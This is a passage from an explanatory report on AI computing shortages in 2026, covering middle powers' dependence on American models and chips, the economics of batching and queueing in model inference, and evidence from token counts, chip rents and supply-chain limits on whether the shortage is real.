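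Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings thinks the agreement can help members resist Chinese pressure, but warns that it also serves American interests. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that called signing Pax Silica a commitment. According to the draft, members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

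The probable target was a rival Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members. But the draft did not mention China, and its wording could also cover an independent project by Europe, Japan and South Korea, which Brookings recommends. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If Washington enforced such a rule, a country might gain a closer relationship with its main supplier but lose the chance to develop an alternative.

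Middle powers have something to bargain with, because American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends trading these specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Brookings advises against using them as threats, because a confrontation would hurt both sides. An exchange of guarantees would be less provocative than an embargo, but both the American government and the AI companies would have to accept it.

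### Using open models or accepting dependence

A government that downloads an open-weight model to its own machines has a copy that nobody can switch off. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies. However, the licence does not require DeepSeek to release a successor.

Brookings recommends keeping open models as a fallback, but their usefulness depends on how far they trail the frontier. *Cut Off* puts the lag at six to nine months for fast followers, while *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts it at about four months and reports that Leicht expects it to grow. ENISA's waits of three and five months were similar. If open models were as strong at hacking as at other tasks, using one might therefore have left the agency about as far behind as waiting for Mythos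 did. For routine office work, a lag of several months hardly matters.

Some dependence may also be sensible. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country could benefit more from spending its money on training nurses and engineers to use AI than on building a mediocre model of its own. To limit the risk of dependence, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends buying from several suppliers and keeping some less advanced capacity at home.

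ENISA's use of both OpenAI and Anthropic is a small example of buying from several suppliers. This approach is cheap and quick, but paying by the token does not reserve any computing capacity. Most middle powers would probably do best to use imported models for ordinary work and run an open model in a secure domestic data centre for the few services that cannot stop. This would reach Leicht's threshold for specialised inference without the cost of running everything domestically.

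### Should Americans come first?

Some American politicians think the shortage of chips is a reason to serve their own country first. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill in December. The Act would not have given American buyers priority over those in Japan or Germany, but Leicht worries that the same reasoning could be applied more broadly, giving American firms first claim on tokens from American models.

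The case for such a rule is that Americans bear many of the burdens of AI. They live near the data centres and may pay more for electricity because of them, so it seems unfair if an American start-up has to wait behind a foreign government. Chips abroad are also harder to protect. Leicht points out that in a serious conflict between the United States and China, a country with 2 million H100-equivalents could change sides and take them with it.

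Giving Americans priority could cut foreign buyers' supply by a much larger percentage than it raises Americans' supply. Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of work, Americans want 90 and foreigners want 30. If everyone receives the same fraction of what they ask for, Americans get 75 units and foreigners get 25. If Americans come first, they get 90 and foreigners get 10, so American supply rises by 20% and foreign supply falls by 60%.

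In Europe's case too, the United States would gain little by keeping chips at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the EU less than 5%. Moving every European chip to the United States would have increased American capacity by less than 7%, and only if there had been enough electricity to run them. It would also have angered countries whose machines and materials the United States needs to make more chips.

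Supporters of wide export add that foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips and models, and that customers who can't buy American AI may turn to open Chinese models. The argument is weaker for tools like Mythos that could help hackers, because the American government may prefer to forgo those sales.

A compromise would keep the most powerful computing in the United States and supply allies with smaller amounts. That would protect the American lead and let allies run many ordinary services at home. But they would still need American permission to use the best models, which is the dependence Leicht warned about.

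## Does serving one user leave less for another?

Arguments about who should get access first usually assume that one customer's use of a model leaves less for another. The reported fear that 70 more companies would slow the government's use of Mythos and the case for serving Americans before foreigners both rest on this assumption. Whether it holds depends on how busy the chips are and what each customer asks for. Much of the work of running a large model is the same for one user as for a hundred, so an extra user often has almost no effect on the others. Once the chips are fully used, an extra user takes capacity from everyone else.

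### How a model writes an answer

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. These include the model's parameters, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The chip can fetch some numbers while it does arithmetic on others, so the slower of the two steps limits the overall speed.

An answer begins with prefill, in which the chips process the user's question and any documents or earlier conversation that come with it. Because the chips can work on all of these tokens at once, they use each block of parameters on thousands of tokens before fetching the next block. They do so much arithmetic for each byte fetched that the speed of arithmetic usually limits prefill.

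Prefill also produces a stored context, called the key-value cache. It holds a set of numbers for every token in the prompt, so the chips don't have to process the whole prompt again for each word of the answer.

The chips then generate the answer in a stage called decode, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, they must read the parameters from memory again, along with the stored context. If they are serving only one user, they do very little arithmetic for the amount of data they read, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time and memory speed limits decode.

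Providers reduce this waste by batching, or serving many users together. The chips fetch each parameter once and use it to compute the next token for everyone in the batch, so another user adds little time to each step until the batch is full. *ShuntServe* (2026), a study of cheap ways to run models, reports that prefill time rises in proportion to batch size, while the time for a decode step hardly grows.

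There is a limit to what batching can save. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes exactly as long as fetching the parameters, for short prompts on a single chip:

critical batch size = (bytes per parameter × arithmetic operations per second) ÷ (2 × bytes fetched per second)

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter needs per token. Below the critical size, adding a user makes every token cheaper without slowing anyone down. Above it, each step takes longer and tokens get no cheaper, so a provider with more requests than this is better off running a second copy of the model.

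### What an extra user costs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, works through a larger example. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters once takes 0.868 milliseconds. Doing this 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers, takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Each user also has a stored context of about 280 megabytes, and fetching that 1,000 times adds roughly half a millisecond. Writing 1,000 tokens for each of B simultaneous users therefore takes about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds.

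| Users at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,151 | 1,151 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,089 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 936 | 375,000 |
| 800 | 1.27 seconds | 789 | 631,000 |
| 870 | 1.30 seconds | 767 | 668,000 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 seconds | 384 | 668,000 |

When the rack goes from serving 100 users to 800, its total output rises almost sixfold, while each user's speed falls by just over a quarter. Adding a 101st user slows the other 100 by about 0.05%.

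While the rack waits for memory during decode, it can use its idle arithmetic units to process the next group's prompts. The gains stop near 870 users, when the arithmetic for all the prompts and answers takes as long as the fetching. Beyond that, adding users doesn't increase the rack's total output. The last row of the table assumes that this total stays the same, so doubling the number of users halves everyone's speed.

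These figures are idealised. Epoch AI rounded its printed coefficients, and using them as printed gives a limit nearer 1,100 users than 870. The calculation also leaves out delays from software and from communication between chips. When Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model, the theory overestimated performance fivefold on average, though it was closer for the runs with the highest throughput. To fit the tests, Epoch AI assumed that the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each decode step takes another five milliseconds. These assumptions lower the rack's peak from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

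The same corrections have a much larger effect on individual users. Applied to the simple formula, they cut each user's speed from 1,089 tokens a second to about 124 when 100 people share the rack, and to about 108 when 800 do. But sharing looks even better than before, because going from 100 users to 800 now raises the rack's output sevenfold while slowing each user by about an eighth. This is because everyone in the batch shares the fixed delay in each step. That delay also means a real rack may keep gaining from extra users well beyond 870.

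Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second could serve at most about 11,400 people at once.

### Fast answers and long prompts

A provider has to choose between faster answers and more of them. In the idealised example, cutting the batch from 800 users to 100 makes each answer 38% faster, but each answer uses nearly six times as much rack time. This helps explain why providers charge several times the standard price for fast service.

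Serving a user at ordinary chat speeds takes much less capacity from others. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) models a provider that promises some customers a minimum speed and sells its remaining capacity to customers who can wait. Each token generated for a customer with guaranteed speed displaces between 1.24 and 1.51 tokens for customers who can wait, depending on the AI model. The provider serves both groups in large batches, so guaranteeing speed reduces its output only moderately.

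Spreading a model over more chips also makes answers faster, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Erdil estimates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could reach about 234 tokens a second for each user with 26 H100s. Adding more chips would then slow it down, because the extra communication would add more time than the chips saved on fetching and arithmetic.

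Prompt length can matter more than answer speed. In Epoch AI's example, gains stop at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts, but at 130 with 25,000-token prompts. The amount of arithmetic grows faster than the prompt because the model compares each token with the ones before it. With 128,000-token prompts, the same chips produce about a fortieth as much output as with 8,000-token prompts.

Long prompts also fill the chips' memory. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) calculates the largest number of users a chip can serve at once by dividing the memory available for stored contexts by the memory each user's context needs. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single request of 64,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes on Hy3, a model that ran on groups of eight chips in the experiments. Those eight chips have 768 gigabytes in total, so they could hold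 at most 76 such requests, and fewer once the model itself is loaded. Another user would then have to wait, even if the arithmetic units had spare capacity.

Requests of this size are common among AI agents, programs that use a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Zou and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, recorded an hour of agent traffic in which the average prompt was 83,000 tokens long. An agent sends the whole history of its task at every step, so most of each prompt usually repeats the previous one. In their traffic, 81% of requests could reuse at least nine-tenths of a stored context. This reuse avoids most of the arithmetic, so an agent does not displace 40 chatbot users each time it takes another step. But the provider has to store the context between steps, and load it back into the chips' memory if it was moved elsewhere.

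### Why waits grow so quickly

A provider can't arrange for requests to arrive at a steady rate, so some must wait even when there is enough capacity on average. The simplest model of a queue has one server, random arrivals and jobs of varying length. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is then:

average time = service time ÷ (1 − load)

The service time is how long a job takes when nobody else is waiting, and the load is the fraction of time the server is busy. The table shows the result for a job that takes ten seconds.

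| Load | Average time to finish | Extra time if load rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% | 50 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 90% | 100 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 98% | 500 seconds | 500 seconds |
| 99% | 1,000 seconds | No limit |

Jobs take twice their service time at 50% load, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, because random arrivals sometimes come in bunches. A server that is idle half the time soon catches up, but one with only 1% of its time to spare is still working through one bunch when the next arrives. An extra customer therefore has almost no effect on others at 50% load but can delay everyone at 98%.

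*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out that AI services differ from this model because answers vary greatly in length, chips handle many requests together, and real traffic comes in sharper bursts than the model assumes. It gives a more general formula that allows for jobs of different lengths. At 90% load, the average time is 5.5 times the service time if all jobs are the same length, and 23.5 times if the standard deviation of job lengths is twice their average. In both cases the delay rises steeply as the server fills up.

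Batching lets a service take on more users before a queue forms. In *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026), a request has to wait only if the batch is full. Until then, a new user can join at once, and everyone's answers slow down a little. A busy service can therefore seem almost unaffected by new users for a long time and then develop a queue quite suddenly.

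Queues can also form while many chips are idle. Zou and colleagues replayed two hour-long records of real agent traffic on a small group of chips. Requests queued for 0.7 seconds at an average load of 29% and for 2.7 seconds at 45%. The simple formula predicts that the wait would only double. The two records may have differed in other ways, but part of the problem was that each task had to stay on the machine holding its stored context, so some machines had queues while others were idle.

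Ideally, all the machines would serve a single queue. Zou and colleagues calculate that at 29% load, the average wait for four machines sharing a queue would be only 3% of the wait for four machines with separate queues. At 45% load, it would be 7%. Their scheduling program moves some requests, along with their stored contexts, to less busy machines. Compared with the best existing program, it cut the average wait for the first token from 4.0 seconds to 1.7 on a group of 32 machines and raised output by 14%. Better software can therefore ease a shortage without new chips, although it helps less when every machine is busy.

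### What reserved capacity costs everyone else

Suppose a provider can serve 100 requests a minute and the public sends 80. By the simple formula, a request takes three seconds on average. The government then reserves capacity for 15 requests a minute but doesn't use it. That leaves capacity for 85, and the average time for the public's requests rises to 12 seconds. If the public sent only 40 requests a minute, the same reservation would raise the average from 1 second to 1.3. If it sent 90, the queue would grow without limit.

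Reserving computing capacity for government agencies takes little from other customers when demand is low, but much more when demand is high, which is when the agencies would most want the reservation. Giving the agencies priority instead wastes less capacity, because other customers can use it whenever the agencies don't need it.

Companies that promise quick answers also keep capacity in reserve, an unsold margin that *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) calls "the price of the service level". These companies also need enough chips for the busiest part of the day. Zhu cites a public marketplace for AI models where traffic in the busiest hour is 2.6 times that in the quietest. If a company had just enough chips for that peak, they would be busy 69% of the time on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin. A company with a third of its chips idle on average over a day may therefore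 still be unable to serve a third more people at the peak.

Discounted batch jobs can fill some of this idle time. *Valve* (2026), which describes a system for sharing chips this way, notes that work with no strict deadline can tolerate interruptions that a live user would not accept. The difficulty is returning the chips to live users quickly enough.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, examined a week of traffic on 1,100 chips that served models with few users. About 38% of the chips' time could have gone to other work if the original model could return in five seconds. The share fell below 8% if the model needed four minutes, roughly how long a large model takes to start from scratch. The company's system shortens the return by keeping the model's parameters in the server's ordinary memory while another model uses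 the chips.

These figures are upper limits for an unusually quiet group of services, and they assume that other work is always available. A typical idle period lasted about a minute, and each chip had to return to its original model about 99 times a day. But most of the idle time came in stretches of more than an hour. An agency that needs a model only in emergencies could lend out its reserved chips for most of the year if it could tolerate a delay of several seconds when it took them back.

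### How much distance matters

Distance adds little delay, even between continents. Light travels through optical fibre at about 204,000 kilometres a second, according to *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of internet resilience, so a signal takes roughly 100 milliseconds to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and return. Writing a 1,000-token answer at 35 tokens a second takes about 29 seconds, nearly 300 times as long.

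Real connections are slower because cables don't follow the shortest route and equipment along the way adds delays. In June 2025, Microsoft measured typical round trips between its data centres at 79 milliseconds between the eastern United States and southern England, 108 between the western United States and eastern Japan, and 230 between southern England and eastern Japan. Even the longest is less than 1% of the time it takes to write the answer.

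Distance delays the first token of a response but hardly affects the gaps between later ones, because the data centre sends out tokens as it produces them, as *AI Greenferencing* (2025) explains. The paper proposes running models next to wind farms, and estimates that a site with a network round trip of up to 20 milliseconds would lengthen the wait for the first token by 1% to 8%.

Distance matters more when a task involves many round trips between the service that handles a request and the chips that run the model. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, multiply the network delay by the number of round trips. Ten round trips between England and Japan would add 2.3 seconds. They assume that a background agent can take between 5 and 60 seconds over a task, so this delay could be serious for the quickest tasks and minor for the rest.

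Luo and Yang assume a limit of 100 to 300 milliseconds for live chat and voice assistants, which makes sense only as the wait for a response to begin. A British voice assistant could probably use chips in the eastern United States, but the delay in reaching chips in Japan would take up most of even a 300-millisecond limit. An ordinary question-and-answer service, with an assumed limit of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds, could use chips in either place. These limits are not measurements of what people will accept.

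Machines that have to react to their surroundings have the clearest need for nearby chips. Leicht gives manufacturing and some financial applications as examples. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box, sometimes after the researchers had moved the target. The researchers tested two control systems, with ten attempts at each setting. When they added a full second of network delay, one system failed every time. The other ran only the largest part of the model remotely and kept camera processing and movement control on a nearby computer. It succeeded in 80% of attempts when the target stayed still and 70% when it moved.

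A robot's own chips have to be small and use little power, so they are not always the fastest choice. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a powerful server on the same site could respond up to about three times as quickly as the robot's own computer, even including the delay from the wireless connection. A data centre 500 kilometres away would add only about five milliseconds of delay in the fibre, so a factory with a reliable network may not need its own server. A frontier model would be too slow for many of these systems wherever it ran, since a model that writes 35 tokens a second takes 29 milliseconds to produce one.

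Chips working together on one task must be much closer to one another than they need to be to their users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that if a training system can tolerate only one millisecond of communication delay, its chips must be within about 100 kilometres of each other. Countries separated by an ocean can therefore share a service that answers users' requests more easily than they can combine their chips into one training system.

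Most questions can be answered far from the user, so a provider can send some of its daytime traffic to a place where it is night and the chips are less busy. Luo and Yang list several obstacles, including data laws, network charges and the need to move or rebuild the stored context. The distant site must also have the right model loaded. If a provider can overcome these obstacles, users in one country compete with users around the world, but peaks in demand are lower than they would be if each country relied on its own chips.

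### When access is rival

Zhu simulated a provider with 512 chips, three models and a typical daily pattern of traffic. On an ordinary Monday, capacity was scarce for only four hours in the evening. One more chip would have been worth an extra $1.51 an hour to the provider at the worst moment, and nothing extra in the other 20 hours. During the peak, a 50% rise in demand for the largest model raised the best price for patient customers of the other two models by 31%, because all three shared the same chips. A user can therefore lose capacity to someone using a different model.

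Outside such peaks, a short question at normal speed takes almost nothing away from other users. It uses some electricity, but much of that is a fixed amount needed to keep the chips running. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* cites measurements in which this fixed part typically makes up about half of the energy attributed to a request, and nearly four-fifths when the chips are lightly loaded and the answer is short.

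Serving one user leaves less for another when the batch or the memory is full. Both fill soonest at busy times, and customers who send long prompts or need very fast answers take up more room. They can also be full at night if the provider uses its idle chips for training or discounted work. An extra user then displaces that work, which may be able to wait until morning. Over several years, even small users can add to the provider's costs, because a provider that expects more of them at peak times has to buy more chips.

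The 70 companies in the Mythos dispute would probably have sent long prompts, so they could have slowed the government's work if the chips were already near capacity. But much of their search for flaws could have run overnight, or stopped whenever an agency needed the chips. A public allowance of short questions would be far easier to accommodate, especially if people could use most of it outside busy hours.

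## Is the shortage real, and will it last?

One customer displaces another only when the chips are running near capacity. Working out how close to capacity they were in 2026 requires combining estimates of what the world's chips could produce, counts of the tokens people used, and the rents companies paid for chips. Rents rose for most of the year, but some fell in November.

### What the world's chips could produce

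In May 2026, Epoch AI multiplied the output of a single rack running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 by the number of racks in the world. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 of GB300 chips, both from its Blackwell generation. Together, these racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

| Prompt length, for a 1,000-token answer | Output tokens per second, all racks |
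|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

So the same chips could seem plentiful to people who ask short questions and scarce to people who run agents. Epoch AI expected all three figures to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Actual use was much lower. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. These counts probably include both the tokens models read and the tokens they write. If a typical prompt has 8,000 tokens and its answer 1,000, one token in nine is output, so 5 billion tokens a second include about 560 million of output. The Blackwell racks could have produced 36 times as much. They could have produced 31 times the output needed with 25,000-token prompts, and 13 times with 128,000-token ones.

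That seems inconsistent with the limits providers were imposing on their customers. But Kimi K2.6 is cheaper to run than the best models. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit while Kimi's maker charged little more than its costs. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run. If every token came from such a model, the chips could have produced three to ten times the output needed. If developers kept half of the chips for research, that would fall to two to five times, before accounting for busy hours or chips not yet installed. The shortage therefore depended heavily on which models people wanted and what else developers did with their chips.

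### How fast demand is growing

Epoch AI's warning of a "compute crunch" rests mainly on growth rates. The number of tokens processed had risen about tenfold in a year, both at Google and in Exponential View's total for all providers. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand roughly triples relative to supply each year.

Both counts are poor measures of demand, though. They combine tokens from large and small models, and a small model uses far less compute per token. Google's count includes its search summaries, many of which are presumably short. Prices also changed during the year, so some of the growth may reflect cheaper tokens rather than a greater need for them.

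A more basic problem is that providers can count only the tokens they served, which leaves out demand from people who gave up when they reached a usage limit. If the number served grew tenfold while the capacity to run a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have had spare capacity, switched to models that needed less compute per token, or given AI a larger share of their chips.

Epoch AI also estimated demand from the heaviest users, software engineers. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about one million output tokens each per day if prompts averaged 25,000 tokens. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees,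 they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, or about 4 billion if they each spent Apple's $300 limit on Kimi K2.6.

The upper figure is calculated as though engineers in every country had an Apple engineer's spending limit and all reached it. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, the same $300 buys only 5 million output tokens, which cuts the total to about 800 million a second. The Meta figure covers all the company's staff, many of whom are not engineers.

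Epoch AI used different prompt lengths for supply and demand when it warned that the Blackwell chips would struggle to meet this demand with long prompts. It assumed 128,000-token prompts for supply, which would limit the chips to 500 million output tokens a second, but 25,000-token prompts for demand. If Meta's 60 trillion tokens had come from the longer prompts, fewer of them would have been output, and engineers worldwide would need only about 30 million output tokens a second. The estimate based on Apple's allowance would still exceed 500 million at Kimi's price.

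### Why the growth figures differ

Epoch AI's figures from later in the year seem to conflict with its May estimate, but they measure different things.

| Growth per year | What grew |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
| 2.6-fold | Computing power of all chips sold to date, in the latest year |
| 3.3-fold | Total computing power, on average since 2022 |
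| 3.4-fold | Output from a fixed model, as estimated in May |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run AI agents, in the latest year |

The 2.5-fold figure, which Epoch AI published in October, is for new chips, and the next two are for the total stock. Suppose companies sell 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units of computing power in four successive years. The stock grows from 1 unit to 3.5, then 9.75, then about 25.4, so it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. Growth in the stock starts higher than growth in sales and falls towards it, which helps explain why the average since 2022, from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, is higher than the latest figure. Sales also grew unusually quickly in 2023, about sixfold. Sales growth may have slowed a little further in 2026, though that could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

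The 4.6-fold figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is higher because newer chips have improved in more than arithmetic. The underlying index also counts memory and the links between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Both matter a great deal for agents, which have long prompts and large stored contexts. Each unit of arithmetic capacity in the chip stock therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

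For agents, supply has been growing faster than the May estimate suggested, but less than half as fast as the proxies for demand, which have grown tenfold. If chips could produce 13 times the output needed, the surplus would last about two years and five months at the May rate of supply growth, and about three years and three months at the newer rate. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows whether tenfold growth will continue.

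### What happened to rents in 2026

Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage because they show what companies pay for chips. They rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, since both were signing large contracts. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in 2025.

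In the table, a spot price is the price of renting a chip now, without a long commitment. The B300 is a more powerful version of the B200, and the GB300 combines B300s with another Nvidia processor. The figures for May to November come from the price-index company Silicon Data, as reported in 钛媒体's Chinese news report *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The weekly figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

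| Chip | Type of rental | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in general | Hourly price, mixed contracts | Early 2026 | Up about 30% |
| B200 | Spot | May to November | Up 28% |
| B200 | 12-month contract | May to November | Up 22% |
| B200 | 24-month contract | May to November | Up 14% |
| B300 and GB300 | Contracts, length not stated | October to November | Down 10% |
| B200 | Implied hourly price | Week to November 28 | Up 4.7%, to $9.52 |
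| B300 | Implied hourly price | Week to November 28 | Down 5.7%, to $10.85 |

The price of a two-year contract depends on what both sides expect rents to be over those two years. If they had expected the shortage to last that long, the two-year price would probably have risen about as much as the spot price. It rose half as much, which suggests they expected chips to become easier to rent.

The 10% figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. The fall was the first monthly decline on record for most of these contracts, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. For much of 2026, hardly anyone could rent new chips for less than three years, because AI developers and large cloud companies had taken nearly all of them on five-year contracts. The few short deals were a poor guide to prices, so part of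 the fall may be a correction of unreliable figures.

Rents also depended on how the chips were connected. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI and rents out computing, said on November 28 that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer. He said tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them significantly, and SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk has an interest in telling customers that prices are going up, but the split makes technical sense because training a large model depends much more on fast links between chips than running a finished one does. Cheaper small clusters could therefore help a company that wants to run an open-weight model but do little for one that wants to train a frontier model.

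### New supply or weaker demand?

SemiAnalysis attributed the November fall to new supply. Nvidia and its partners were adding more than 600 megawatts of computing, mostly for rental contracts of one to three years. Each rack of 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, so 600 megawatts could power at most about 430,000 GPUs. SpaceX was building another 3 gigawatts and planned to offer it for short rentals before it had customers. A change in American export rules had also freed about 300 megawatts previously rented to foreign customers. By late 2026 a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, which had been almost impossible earlier in the year.

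Other reports point to weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that was testing the assumption of insatiable demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that people who buy and sell computing suspected some developers had rented too much. EconoTimes reported that Sam Altman had said chipmakers were projecting more chips than OpenAI expected to use.

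The number of deals helps to show whether prices fell because demand weakened or because supply grew. If demand had weakened, rentals should have fallen along with prices. SemiAnalysis reported that trading picked up as prices fell, which favours the supply explanation. Both could still be true, because a start-up that sublets servers it no longer needs adds to the supply.

The strongest buyers were still looking for chips. Musk said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok models, so that it could use all of Colossus 2's unrented capacity for training. He wanted only chips that were already switched on, with good software support and security. A company can therefore be short of working chips even while sellers offer chips for delivery in a few months.

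SemiAnalysis expects a larger change in 2028, when it forecasts that worldwide spending on AI chips will fall by 28%, to $758 billion, according to 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. That implies spending of just over $1 trillion in 2027. The fall would mean that buyers no longer thought it worth adding chips so quickly. The supply of computing would not shrink, because $758 billion would still buy many new chips and most of the old ones would keep working.

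### What limits expansion

To make an AI chip, TSMC first prints the circuits that do the arithmetic on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In a step called advanced packaging, it then mounts the finished circuits next to stacks of fast memory, on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. The short, dense connections let the chip fetch data quickly. The chip then needs a building, electricity and cooling. A shortage at any stage holds up the rest, and ending one shortage often reveals another.

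Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory but only about 12% of its most advanced circuits. They could therefore get more circuits by outbidding phone makers, but there was little packaging or memory left to buy.

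TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection that capacity would grow from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that the gap between packaging supply and demand was on course to shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Chips still took as long to arrive as before, because fast memory had become the main limit.

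The memory shortage will probably take longer to fix. Manufacturers use the same factory capacity to make the fast memory in AI chips and the ordinary memory in computers, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. Alderson, a software developer, wrote in spring 2026 that the price of one common type of computer memory had risen from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expected supply to stay tight until many new factories opened in 2028. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of fast memory to estimate how many AI chips the industry can make through 2027.

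The table shows how long it takes to relieve each limit. Several stages can overlap, so the times should not be added together.

| Limit | Lead time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Two to three years to build, then one to two to reach full output | Converting older production lines |
| Advanced packaging | Output could rise by well over half in about a year | Little needed if expansion continues |
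| Fast memory | New factories expected in 2028 | Making less ordinary memory |
| Grid electricity | Four years on average in the United States | Generating power on site from gas |
| Data centre building | 18 to 24 months in most American markets | Factory-made modules |
| Installing delivered chips | A few weeks to three months | Preparing power and cooling in advance |

The lower figures need some care. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports a claim by the chip company Positron AI that modular data centres can go from land and power to working models in 90 to 120 days. This estimate excludes the wait for power, which is often the longest, and Positron sells servers for such sites. The last row comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year.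 Some owners take much longer. 快科技 mentions GB300 racks that Amazon bought for $5 billion in 2025 and had still not put into use.

Alderson thought that shortages of power, chips, memory or construction workers were delaying data centres, and that people often misread the delays as a sign that investors were losing interest. Money may become a limit as well. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors, and a fall in confidence could slow construction even if chips and power were available.

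The largest developers can escape these limits for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Other users could find chips scarce throughout that time, even as the total supply tripled each year. After that, the two companies' compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

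### How much of the shortage is chosen?

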